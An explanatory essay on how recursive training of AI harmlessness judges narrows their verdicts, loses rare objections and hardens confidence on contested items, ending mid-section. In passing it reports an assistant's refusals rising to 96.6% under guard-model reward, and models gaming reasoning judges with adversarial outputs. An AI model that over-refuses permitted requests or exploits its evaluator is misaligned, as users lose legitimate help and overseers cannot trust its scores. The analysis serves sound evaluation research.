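# Loss of Diversity and Calibration in AI Ethics and Harmlessness Judgments as a Sign of Recursive Training

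## What it means for AI judgments to narrow and harden

Developers of AI systems need very large numbers of decisions about text, such as whether a request is dangerous, whether an answer is acceptable, or which of two answers would do less harm. People once made most of these decisions, but AI models now make many of them. Developers train new models on the results, and some of those models then label text themselves. Researchers call it recursive training when one model's output becomes training material for the next. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that recursive training on ordinary text can narrow the range of what a model produces, make rare content disappear, and eventually make the model worse at its tasks.

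Judgments about ethics and harm might change in the same way. A *judge* here is a model that labels or scores text for harmlessness. After several rounds of training on earlier judges' labels, a judge might *narrow*, meaning that it uses fewer of the available verdicts, ratings or reasons. It might also *harden*, meaning that it becomes more confident in one verdict on cases that divide people, with its probabilities moving towards 0 or 1. Either could happen while the average verdict stays the same, so a developer who watched only the average would miss it.

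### What a harmlessness label records

A harmlessness label is a verdict on a piece of text under some policy. The simplest labels are "safe" and "unsafe", but many schemes also allow for uncertainty. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a safety dataset from Nvidia, lets annotators choose "safe", "needs caution" or one of a list of hazards such as threats and self-harm. A label can also be a comparison. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) has a model pick the less harmful of two answers under a written principle.

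One verdict often summarizes several opinions. At least three people annotated each item in AEGIS2.0, and they agreed about 74% of the time. The developers then took a majority vote and reduced the result to safe or unsafe. A vote discards the *human share*, which is the fraction of human raters who give an item a particular label, so shares of 0.6 and 0.95 for "harmful" both become "harmful". A *hard label* records only the voted verdict, while a *soft label* keeps the share. The loss matters most on a *contested item*, one that substantially divides informed people.

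*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much information a hard label discards. Li and colleagues asked 100 people to rate each of 150 prompts for harmfulness and compared the ratings with the output of WildGuard, a safety classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, WildGuard's probabilities differed from the human ratings by 0.364 on average and its hard verdicts by 0.403, which was worse than the 0.386 for random guesses. The test was harsh, though, because Li and colleagues had deliberately filled their set with borderline prompts.

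### How labels train the next judge

A preference model learns from examples that each contain a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. Training adjusts the model to give that answer the higher score. Developers then use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains an assistant to be more likely to produce high-scoring answers. A safety classifier, or guard model, instead learns to predict a label directly from a prompt or an answer.

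Either kind of model can label new text. Training another judge on those labels counts as one *generation*. A *lineage* is a chain of judges, each trained on labels from the one before.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes most of one cycle of this loop. Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models that label content as safe, unsafe, or "controversial", which means its harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The team built it roughly as follows.

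1. It gathered more than 1.19 million examples, some of which people had annotated. For the unlabelled ones, several general-purpose Qwen models proposed labels and a vote decided between them, with a small hand-labelled set as the reference.
2. It split the data into halves, trained a stricter and a looser guard on each half, and had them label the other half. Where their predictions conflicted, the item became "controversial".
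3. It split the data again and relabelled it once more, with the model Qwen3-32B as teacher, to remove what the team regarded as annotation errors.
4. It used the finished guard as the reward for training Qwen3-4B, a small assistant. An answer earned 1 if the guard returned "safe" for both the reasoning and the final text, and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" therefore earned the same as "unsafe".

Training strongly shifted the assistant toward the guard's preferences. In the assistant's non-reasoning mode, refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6% of requests, until the team added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. The process would become recursive if a Qwen model trained this way later voted on the labels for another guard.

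The Qwen Team credits Step 3 with making verdicts easier to separate, and scores on standard benchmarks rose by about a point or less on average. Removing mistakes would have that effect, but pushing contested items towards one end or the other might have it too, and a benchmark score would not distinguish the two.

An AI judge can also influence later judges without labeling any of their training data. For conversations that people had voted unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues used a jury of three models to label whether the AI's response was itself harmful. They chose the jury's models and instructions by how well its labels correlated with those of WildGuard, a model whose training data was 85% generated by GPT-4. WildGuard and GPT-4 thus indirectly influence any classifier trained on the resulting dataset, AEGIS2.0, although people still judged each whole conversation first.

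### Why the hard cases have no outside check

Recursive training is safer when a check outside the models can reject bad outputs. A proof checker, for example, tests a formal proof line by line and rejects an invalid step no matter how many models rate it valid. No such test exists for contested harmlessness labels, and the obvious substitutes are inadequate.

Two existing safety benchmarks reward opposite verdicts on borderline prompts, so choosing one as the standard means choosing a policy. When the Qwen Team counted "controversial" prompts as unsafe, its largest guard model scored 91.4 out of 100 on Aegis, the forerunner of AEGIS2.0, and 68.8 on a moderation benchmark from OpenAI. When the team counted them as safe, the model scored 76.0 on Aegis and 81.3 on the OpenAI benchmark.

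Experts do not settle the matter either, at least in the one field with direct evidence. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper traces the disagreement to the clinicians' differing frameworks and norms, so more careful rating would not remove it.

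A panel of other AI judges is cheaper, but *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six of them on about 350 safety prompts and found that they gave contrasting judgments on the same input and were less reliable when the criterion was subjective. Using a judge's score as the training target adds another danger. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before scoring earned high scores by learning to write adversarial outputs, which exploit the judge's weaknesses.

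*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three sources of disagreement among annotators: mistakes, which better training can reduce; vague policy wording, which a rewrite can fix; and differences in values. It acknowledges that the line between vagueness and values is blurry, because clarifying a policy often means taking a side. Li and colleagues also found that disagreement varies systematically with who the raters are and what the prompt describes. But the raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so a person's demographics are a poor predictor of their verdict.

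Some labels are still clearly right or wrong. If 95 out of 100 people call a request harmful, an AI judge that labels it "harmless" is wrong by any standard a developer would use. Requests that divide people lack such a check, so a judge's labels for them could drift a long way before anyone could show that it had made a mistake.

### Spread, tail and confidence

Suppose a judge labels the same prompt 100 times and answers "harmful" 60 times. Its answers vary a good deal, so its *within-item spread* on that prompt is large. If it answered "harmful" 99 times, the spread would be small. When a judge instead reports the probability that a prompt is harmful, a single answer shows the spread, which is large at 0.6 and small at 0.99.

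*Between-item spread* is how much the judge's average answer differs from one item to another. It can be zero even when within-item spread is at its maximum, as with a judge that gives every prompt in a test set a probability of 0.5.

The *tail* is the set of rare verdicts, extreme ratings and seldom-used reasons, such as a privacy objection that appears in one judgment out of fifty. Losing that objection would barely change an average because it is rare.

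Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, measured similar quantities in scientific peer review. They trained a model on human-era conference reviews, had it write new reviews, and trained successors on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the reviews were generated. Going from 0% to 100% made three reviews of the same paper about 11% more alike in meaning, which resembles a fall in within-item spread. Reviews of different papers became about 5% less diverse, which resembles a fall in between-item spread. Ratings also became more concentrated, with the share of papers given a 6 rising from 33.4% to 40.0% and the share given a 3 falling from 20.1% to 11.2%. Exact agreement with the official recommendation fell only from 74.6% to 72.5%.

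*Confidence* is how sure a judge is of a verdict. The judge may state it as a figure, or it can be inferred from the judge's probabilities or repeated answers. *Calibration* is how well confidence matches some reference frequency. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. For factual questions, the reference is how often the answers are right. Contested items have no right answer to count, so the result depends on which reference is chosen. If 60 people in 100 call a prompt harmful, a confidence of 0.99 in "harmful" fits the majority vote but is far above the 60% who agree. Any report of a judge's calibration therefore needs to name the reference.

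A model trained on its own output can become overconfident while its accuracy barely changes. Sumit and colleagues trained a small model on its own answers to general-knowledge questions for five rounds and tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice items. Accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%. From a calibrated start, the model became overconfident by about five percentage points, and its accuracy on the fifth of items where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The researchers could measure this because the questions had known answers. Applying the result to harmlessness judgments is an inference.

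### A ten-item example

The following numbers are invented. For each of ten prompts, we have the share of people who labeled it "harmful". Two AI judges from the same lineage, three generations apart, each estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful.

| Item | Human share | First judge | Judge three generations later | Majority verdict (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | harmless |
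| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | harmless |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | harmless |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | harmless |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | harmless |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 | harmful |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.95 | harmful |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | harmful |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | harmful |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | harmful |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

The human scores and both judges' scores average 0.50. Both judges, like the people, put items 1 to 5 below 0.50 and items 6 to 10 above it, so each judge flags five of the ten prompts and agrees with the human majority on all ten. An auditor who tracked only the mean score, the number of prompts flagged or the agreement with the human majority would report that nothing had changed.

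Items 4 to 7 are different. Forty people in 100 consider item 4 harmful. Over 100 runs, the first judge would return "harmful" about 35 times and its descendant about 5 times. A company that sends every prompt scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer would send four of the ten under the first judge and none under its descendant, so the reviewers would no longer see the prompts that might have alerted them to the problem.

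The example also shows why "less diverse" is too loose a description. The later judge's scores vary less on each item but differ more between items than before. In the peer-review experiment, both kinds of spread shrank.

### What such a change would be evidence of

The claim to be tested is that finding these changes in a judge is evidence of recursive training, meaning that the judge learned from earlier judges' labels. Nobody appears to have trained successive generations of harmlessness judges while tracking spread, tail and confidence together, so the case rests on related experiments. In addition to the two on peer review and question answering, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that repeated training on synthetic text widened demographic disparities even as perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, improved. This is a different kind of harm, but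 a good score on the main metric concealed it in the same way.

Causes other than recursive training can have similar effects. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared how successive releases of a judge model scored research proposals. The newer version of one model, Mistral-Small, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, which suggests a fault in how the model converted its assessment into a number. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attribute the overconfidence of guard models to their narrow training objective, which would affect even the first generation. Training a model to follow human preferences may also reduce variety, though the studies reviewed in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) report mixed results.

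A judge could also go through many generations of recursive training without narrowing, so a lack of narrowing does not establish that its labels came from people. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the sharpening in their experiment to fitting each generated answer twice, and the rest to a sampling rule that cut off unlikely words. When they removed both, in a single run, the spread of the model's output stayed about the same through the recursion. Finding the pattern is evidence of recursion only to the extent that recursion produces it more often than a new model version, a different training objective or a reworded prompt does.

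## How repeated training changes a contested judgment

If 40 out of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a judge that has learned this share exactly will answer "harmful" with a probability of 0.40. Its answers then train a second judge, whose answers train a third. Whether the later judges stay near 0.40 depends largely on how the developer turns answers into training labels. A developer might keep every answer, take a majority vote over several, or keep only the answers that a scorer rates highest. The effect of each method is easy to calculate if every new judge exactly reproduces the share of "harmful" labels in its training data. Real networks do not do this, so the results need correcting afterwards.

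### Sampling

A judge that calls a prompt harmful with probability 0.40 labels it n times, and the next judge is trained on all n labels. With ten labels, exactly four will be "harmful" only about a quarter of the time. If three are, the next judge starts from 0.30, and the training has no mechanism for returning it to 0.40.

Call the current probability p and the next judge's probability p′. On average p′ equals p, because random draws favour neither verdict. A convenient measure of within-item spread is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the judge always gives the same answer. The variance of p′ is p(1 − p)/n, so the average of p′² is p² + p(1 − p)/n. It follows that:

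average of p′(1 − p′) = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n)

Each generation multiplies the expected spread by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of labels per generation. After five generations, 59% of the expected spread remains with ten labels per generation, and 95% remains with 100.

Geneticists use this process, called the Wright-Fisher model, to describe how the frequency of a gene variant changes by chance in a finite population. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, showed that a minimal model of a learner retrained on its predecessor's output reproduces the Wright-Fisher model exactly. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed the two-outcome version used here. Every lineage ends at 0 or 1, and the probability that it ends at 1 equals the starting share. For the example prompt, 60% of lineages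 would end with a judge that always answers "harmless" and 40% with one that always answers "harmful".

The average over all those lineages is still 0.40. The same holds within one lineage if it judges many such prompts and each drifts independently. The variance lost within each prompt's labels becomes variance between prompts. After five generations with ten labels each, a typical prompt would be about 0.31 from its starting point, but the average over 100 prompts would probably be within a few hundredths of 0.40.

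Rare verdicts are likely to disappear first. A label with share p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a judge gives a verdict 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 draws will not include it. For a verdict with a 40% share, the chance is about 1 in 27,000. Under the assumptions here, a judge trained on draws without the label gives it zero probability and cannot pass it on. This loss does not show in the average across judges, which stays at 5% because the 64% of judges whose draws included the label use it 7.8% of the time on average.

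Drift is slow when each prompt has many labels. Suresh and colleagues found that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original data. For a contested prompt with n labels, half of the spread disappears after about 0.7n generations, which is seven generations for ten labels and 700 for a thousand. Sampling alone is a plausible threat to a judge only if few labels effectively bear on each item.

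### Majority voting

Now suppose that the developer draws five answers for each training label and keeps the majority verdict. The label is "harmful" if three, four or five of the answers are, which has this probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A share of 0.40 becomes 0.32 after one vote. If each new judge learns the resulting share and the developer votes again, it falls to 0.19 and then 0.05. By then p(1 − p) has fallen to 19% of its original value, whereas sampling ten labels for three generations would have left 73%. Collecting more labels would not help, because the vote itself moves the share. Adding voters makes the drop larger, and with eleven votes 0.40 falls to 0.25 in one generation.

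Developers have good reason to use majority voting, since a judge that is right 95% of the time on a prompt becomes right 99.9% of the time when five of its judgments are put to a vote. But voting reduces minority views as much as it reduces mistakes, so a legitimate objection that appears in 5% of judgments also shrinks to about 0.1% in a single generation.

A prompt at 0.60 moves in the opposite direction, to 0.68, 0.81 and 0.95. In a test set with equal numbers of prompts at 0.40 and 0.60, the mean would stay at 0.50 and no majority verdict would change, as in the ten-item example. If most contested prompts lay below 0.50, the mean would fall. A prompt at exactly 0.50 stays there, but five-way voting nearly doubles any small departure from 0.50 each generation.

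The formula assumes that the votes are independent, which is reasonable for repeated samples from one judge. A panel of different models, such as the one the Qwen Team used to propose labels, may share training data and make the same errors. If all five models always gave the same answer, the vote would match any single model's answer and would not sharpen the share. Real panels probably fall between independence and complete agreement.

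### Selection by a scorer

In the third method, the judge answers twice and a scorer chooses which answer to keep. Say the scorer mildly prefers "harmful", choosing it two times in three when the answers differ. They differ with a probability of 2p(1 − p). An indifferent scorer would keep "harmful" in half of those cases, so the preference adds 2p(1 − p) × (2/3 − 1/2), and the new share is:

p′ = p + p(1 − p)/3

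If p starts at 0.40, it rises to 0.48, 0.56, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.79 over five generations. By then, the judge usually calls the prompt harmful, although most people consider it harmless. Voting cannot cause this reversal because it always strengthens the existing majority. The spread is also awkward for an auditor to use, because it rises from 0.24 to 0.25 as p crosses the middle and only later falls, reaching 0.17 by the fifth generation.

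*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a generator produces K candidates, and a curator picks one with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the candidate's reward. The expected value of eʳ then rises in each generation by at least a fixed multiple of its variance. The variance eventually falls to zero, and the model converges on the highest-reward outputs it could produce at the start. Because variation in reward drives the change, the shift in the two-verdict example is largest for the most contested prompts.

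Their result also connects this loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the number of candidates is very large, t rounds of selection and retraining have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 1/t. Each additional round therefore lets the model move further from the original, even if the developer never runs reinforcement learning.

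Ferbach and colleagues tested this on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. At each of ten retraining steps, they generated 50,000 images with the model and used a classifier's scores to select 2,500 for training. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in the most likely class for each image. Although this reward didn't specify a class, the class proportions still became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

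The second run bears directly on safety labels, because a developer who discards low-confidence labels as probable errors is selecting by confidence. If a guard model is more confident about threats than about medical advice, that filter would keep verdicts about threats more often, even if nobody intended it. The run used pictures, so applying its result to safety labels is an inference, though the mechanism does not depend on the data being pictures.

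Mixing real images back into the training data limited the damage. When they made up two thirds of the mixture, class proportions stayed roughly even, while the reward rose and then levelled off. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model when some curators were hostile.

The proof also assumes that the scorer's preferences stay fixed. In a lineage of judges, the scorer may be an earlier judge or a model trained on that judge's labels. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models preferences that change with the generator, and lists preference drift and diversity collapse among the risks. Gilestro simulated an extreme case in which 60 agents were scored on agreement with one another instead of on the truth, and they converged on a confident but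 wrong consensus.

### From one prompt to a trained network

The sampling calculation treats n as the number of labels for one prompt. Many training sets contain just one label per prompt, and with n = 1 the formula predicts that all spread disappears in a single generation. Trained networks usually avoid this because they generalise. A judge trained on 1,000 similar prompts with one label each, 400 of which are labelled "harmful", can learn that prompts of this kind are harmful about 40% of the time. The effective n for a prompt therefore lies between the number of labels on that prompt and the number on all the prompts the network treats as similar. Nobody knows this value for a harmlessness judge, so developers cannot use the formula to work out how many generations are safe.

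Generalisation also weakens the claim that drift leaves the mean unchanged, because that claim assumes judgments on different prompts drift independently. If a network treats 100 prompts as one kind of case, its judgments on them will tend to move together, and their average in a given lineage can drift as far as the judgment on a single prompt would. In the peer-review experiment by Ho and colleagues, spread fell both within and between papers. Independent drift would have increased the spread between papers, so something in that training pulled the reviews towards a common answer.

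Gilestro measured how trained networks depart from the sampling model by running several kinds through the same loop. Networks that generated sequences smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items they had never seen, and so collapsed more slowly than the sampling model predicts. An image generator sharpened the distribution by concentrating on common items and collapsed faster. When trained only on its own output, it went from producing 30 kinds of image to one within 15 generations.

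Smoothing makes rare verdicts harder to audit. A smoothing network may keep every item in its repertoire but get the proportions badly wrong, so Gilestro found that counting the surviving rare items overstated the network's health. Likewise, a judge might still occasionally raise a privacy objection long after the share of such objections had fallen well below that in human judgments.

The training loss also increases confidence. The standard loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the labelled answer. If a contested prompt appears once in the training data, with the hard label "harmless", the loss on that prompt keeps falling until the probability of "harmful" reaches zero. With a soft label of 0.40 for "harmful", the loss is lowest when the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.40. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (Kallel, Tölle and colleagues, 2026)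 explains that when a model can separate its training classes perfectly, this loss has no finite minimum, so continued training keeps making the model more certain. The paper's tests used images. The repeated fitting and truncated sampling in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues had a similar effect.

### Model collapse and the replies to it

Research on these loops grew out of concern that language models would be trained on internet text written largely by earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined this possibility and called the resulting decline model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often has much less variance.

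They named three sources of error that build up over generations. The main one is the finite sample, as in the calculation above. The others are limits on what a model can represent and imperfections in the training procedure.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each generation wrote continuations of blocks of the original text, and the next generation trained on those continuations. Later generations became worse at predicting real articles when they trained on none of the original text, but only slightly worse when each also trained on a random 10% of it.

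Shumailov and colleagues wrote the continuations in their experiment with beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of drawing at random. This makes the set-up closer to voting than to pure sampling, so the result does not show how much damage finite samples would do alone. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also a long tail of text that it would never have generated. In a judge, new errors can thus replace rare verdicts that were lost, and an auditor who counts unusual verdicts without reading them could mistake the errors for those rare verdicts.

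The best-known reply is that the experiment discarded too much data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing each generation's training set with adding new synthetic data to everything already collected. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Replacement increased the error on held-out stories, while accumulation kept it level or reduced it. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because performance still declined when they replaced the original stories with an equally large but fully synthetic set.

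Their theory explains why, using a chain of linear regressions. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after n generations the test error is n times its initial value. Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so it contributes only 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its initial value.

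The same reasoning applies to the contested prompt under sampling. If the pool starts with ten human labels and each judge adds ten more, about 95% of the expected spread remains after five generations, compared with 59% under replacement. The expected figure never drops below about 94%, however long the process runs.

Random errors partly cancel across batches, but voting lowers a share of 0.40 in every batch. Accumulating the data slows this loss a great deal but doesn't stop it, because the effect of the i-th batch shrinks only in proportion to 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. When the five-vote calculation is run on an accumulating pool, the share falls from 0.40 to 0.24 after five generations and continues towards zero.

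Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated all their synthetic data by random sampling. They left two cases for future work: deterministic generation, in which a model always gives its most likely answer, and filtering of the output by people. Safety pipelines commonly take a single best verdict or filter what they collect, so the reassuring result covers only the milder case of random sampling without filtering.

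Some rare material disappeared even where accumulation worked. In one experiment on pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still varied the main features, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulation can let in so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained only on real data.

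The amount of human data needed also depends on the mechanism. Gilestro found that when diversity is lost through sampling, what remains depends on the number of real examples per generation and hardly at all on their share of the training set. As long as real examples are a minority, one per generation preserves about two thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the rest of the set contains hundreds of items or millions. Rare items need more real examples, because an objection that appears in one human judgment out of 50 has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 50.

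Under voting, the share of human labels does matter. If half the labels for the example prompt in every generation are individual human verdicts and half are voted machine labels, the judge settles at about 0.25. If only 1% are human, it ends up below 0.01, even if there are thousands of human labels. Human labels that a developer has already reduced to a majority verdict would make the problem worse, because they would all be "harmless" for this prompt.

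Later work shows that the content of the human data also matters. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh model of one to two billion parameters on a growing pool of human and synthetic text. In one collection of tweets, quality and diversity barely changed when a sixteenth of the new text was synthetic, and the losses levelled off once the synthetic share reached about half. Other collections were more robust, and the largest drops on Wikipedia came at intermediate synthetic shares.

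To find out why, the researchers divided four of the collections into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each. Clusters with more varied wording tended to deteriorate more, while better-written clusters and those with more varied meaning tended to deteriorate less. When they trained models on several kinds of site together, a site's output depended almost entirely on the human data from that same site. Only three of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed from one site to another. Gilestro found something similar in simulation, where real data about one topic preserved about half of its rare items, but the same amount of data spread over ten topics preserved 7%. If judges behave the same way, human labels about self-harm would do little to protect minority verdicts about privacy.

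In the part of their study closest to a contested judgment, Kovač and colleagues trained chains of models on tweets by US senators, in five mixtures ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. Over the generations, extreme tweets on both sides gave way to neutral ones. The average lean shrank when the human data were strongly partisan, grew when they were moderately left-wing, and shifted from right to left when they were moderately right-wing. Llama 3.3 70B rated the lean, so its biases may have affected the figures.

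Those chains narrowed towards the middle, whereas voting on two verdicts pushes a judge towards the extremes. A judge with three labels could therefore stop using the two extreme ones as it calls more and more prompts "controversial". Its tail would shrink even though it had not become more certain that anything was harmful or harmless.

### Which measures each mechanism moves

The table shows the expected direction of change for a judge that chooses between two verdicts and gets no fresh human labels. The entries for sampling assume that items drift independently, and the last row is based on the training-loss argument.

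| Mechanism | Mean over many items | Spread | Tail | Confidence on a contested item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling n labels | No systematic change | Falls within items by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation; rises between items | Rare verdicts vanish by chance, with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ in a generation | Drifts to 0 or 1, sometimes against the human majority |
| Majority voting | Steady only if items balance around 0.5 | Falls quickly within items; rises between items on opposite sides of 0.5 | Rare verdicts almost vanish in one generation | Hardens towards the existing majority |
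| Selection by a scorer | Moves towards the preferred verdict | Can rise at first; eventually falls both within and between items | A rare verdict vanishes, or takes over if the scorer prefers it | Hardens towards the preferred verdict, even against the majority |
| Long training on hard labels | Steady only if items balance around 0.5 | Falls within items | Rare verdicts lose probability but may never reach zero | Moves towards 0 or 1 |

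## Choosing a fixed test set and a human reference

A developer can detect these changes only by giving every judge in a lineage the same items. If the items differ between generations, a fall in spread might simply be due to easier prompts. An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of items, with fixed human labels, that every new judge scores. Without the human labels, a developer could compare a judge only with its predecessor, and couldn't tell whether it had moved towards people's views or away from them.

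### What the set should contain

An anchor set needs clearly harmless, clearly harmful, contested and rare items. Nearly everyone agrees about the clear items, so a judge that gets them wrong has an ordinary accuracy problem. Hardening would appear on the contested items. Rare items call for an unusual verdict or reason. For example, a request to work out where a stranger lives from the background of a holiday photo mainly raises a privacy objection.

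The test set should have a much larger share of contested items than ordinary traffic does. Suppose contested items make up 2% of traffic, and a judge's within-item spread on them falls from 0.24 to 0.08. In a random sample of traffic, the average spread would fall by about 0.003, too little to notice. Reporting results separately for each kind of item, or *stratum*, shows the full fall of 0.16.

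The developer can still estimate figures for ordinary traffic by weighting each stratum by how common it is. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this at Cisco. For each category of harm, they sampled 200 conversations that an existing system had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, then reweighted the results. Harassment made up only 0.88% of production traffic, so a random sample of 1,200 would have contained about 11 cases.

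Each stratum should also cover every type of harm in the policy, because a judge might narrow on one type while staying stable on the others.

### Selecting contested items

One way to look for contested items is to select prompts that a classifier scores near 0.5. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, used this method to build AIMS, a dataset for training safety classifiers. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, and ran them on the rest. They gave the prompts with an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65 to six university students, who described what the user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The researchers kept 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

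When they reduced the ratings to safe or harmful, 27.5% of prompts had a different label from the original. Of all prompts, 15.2% moved from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the proportion labelled harmful rose by only about three percentage points.

The 27.5% is not an error rate for the original labels. On the 225 prompts that more than one student rated, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If safe and harmful ratings were about equally common, two students would have disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts, so they differed from the original labels only a little more often than from one another. Some changes were probably corrections, since a model trained on the new labels scored 0.811 on held-out tests and one trained on the old labels scored 0.800. The 27.5% and the kappa both come from prompts selected for difficulty,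 so neither would hold for ordinary traffic.

This selection method has drawbacks for an anchor set because a classifier's uncertainty poorly predicts human disagreement. In AIMS, about 40% of annotator pairs gave a prompt the same extreme rating, either "completely safe" or "completely harmful".

The method can also create a false sign of hardening. A classifier's score partly reflects chance errors, and selecting prompts with scores near 0.5 picks out those where these errors pushed the score towards the middle. A new judge makes different errors, so its scores on the same prompts will tend to lie farther from 0.5 even without recursive training.

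Selecting items by human ratings removes the dependence on a classifier, but the selection can still be wrong by chance. A prompt that splits five people 3–2 may not divide a larger group. A developer can avoid this problem by using one group of raters to sort items into strata and a second group to measure the human shares.

### How many people should rate each item

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) notes that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. That is too few to measure what share of people would call an item harmful. If the true share is p and n people rate the item, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured share and the true share, is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows how this and two other quantities depend on the number of raters.

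| Raters per item | Standard error when the true share is 0.5 | Average measured spread, as a percentage of the true spread | Chance of missing a reason that 1 person in 20 would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 67% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 80% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 95% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 98% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.6% |

With five raters, a prompt that divides people evenly will produce a 4–1 or 5–0 split 38% of the time and so look fairly clear. With 50 raters, a split of 40–10 or wider almost never happens for such a prompt.

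Small panels also make people look more united than they are. With n raters, the measured spread averages 1 − 1/n of its true value, for the same reason that a judge's spread shrinks under sampling. With five raters, an evenly split item has an average measured spread of 0.20 instead of 0.25, so a judge whose spread had fallen by a fifth would appear to match people. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects the average over many items, but not the value for any single item.

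Rater noise matters more when we measure how far one judge is from people than when we compare two judges, because then both are scored against the same frozen shares. If the right probability is 0.5, a judge that gives exactly 0.5 would still appear to be off by 0.19 on average against five raters, and by about 0.06 against 50.

Clear items need fewer raters. At a true share of 0.95, ten raters give a standard error of 0.07, the same as 50 raters give at a share of 0.5. A set with 200 clear items rated by ten people each, and 400 contested or rare items rated by 50 each, would need 22,000 ratings. At 57 seconds per rating, the median in AIMS, they would take about 350 hours.

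These calculations assume that ratings are independent, but the same people rate many items, and one strict rater raises the harmful share on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, for one error measure, the best number of raters per item in DICES rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), whether to pay for more raters or more items depends on the objective. Some comparisons between two options benefit more from extra items, but an anchor set needs an accurate human share for each contested item, which favours extra raters.

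### Whose judgments form the reference

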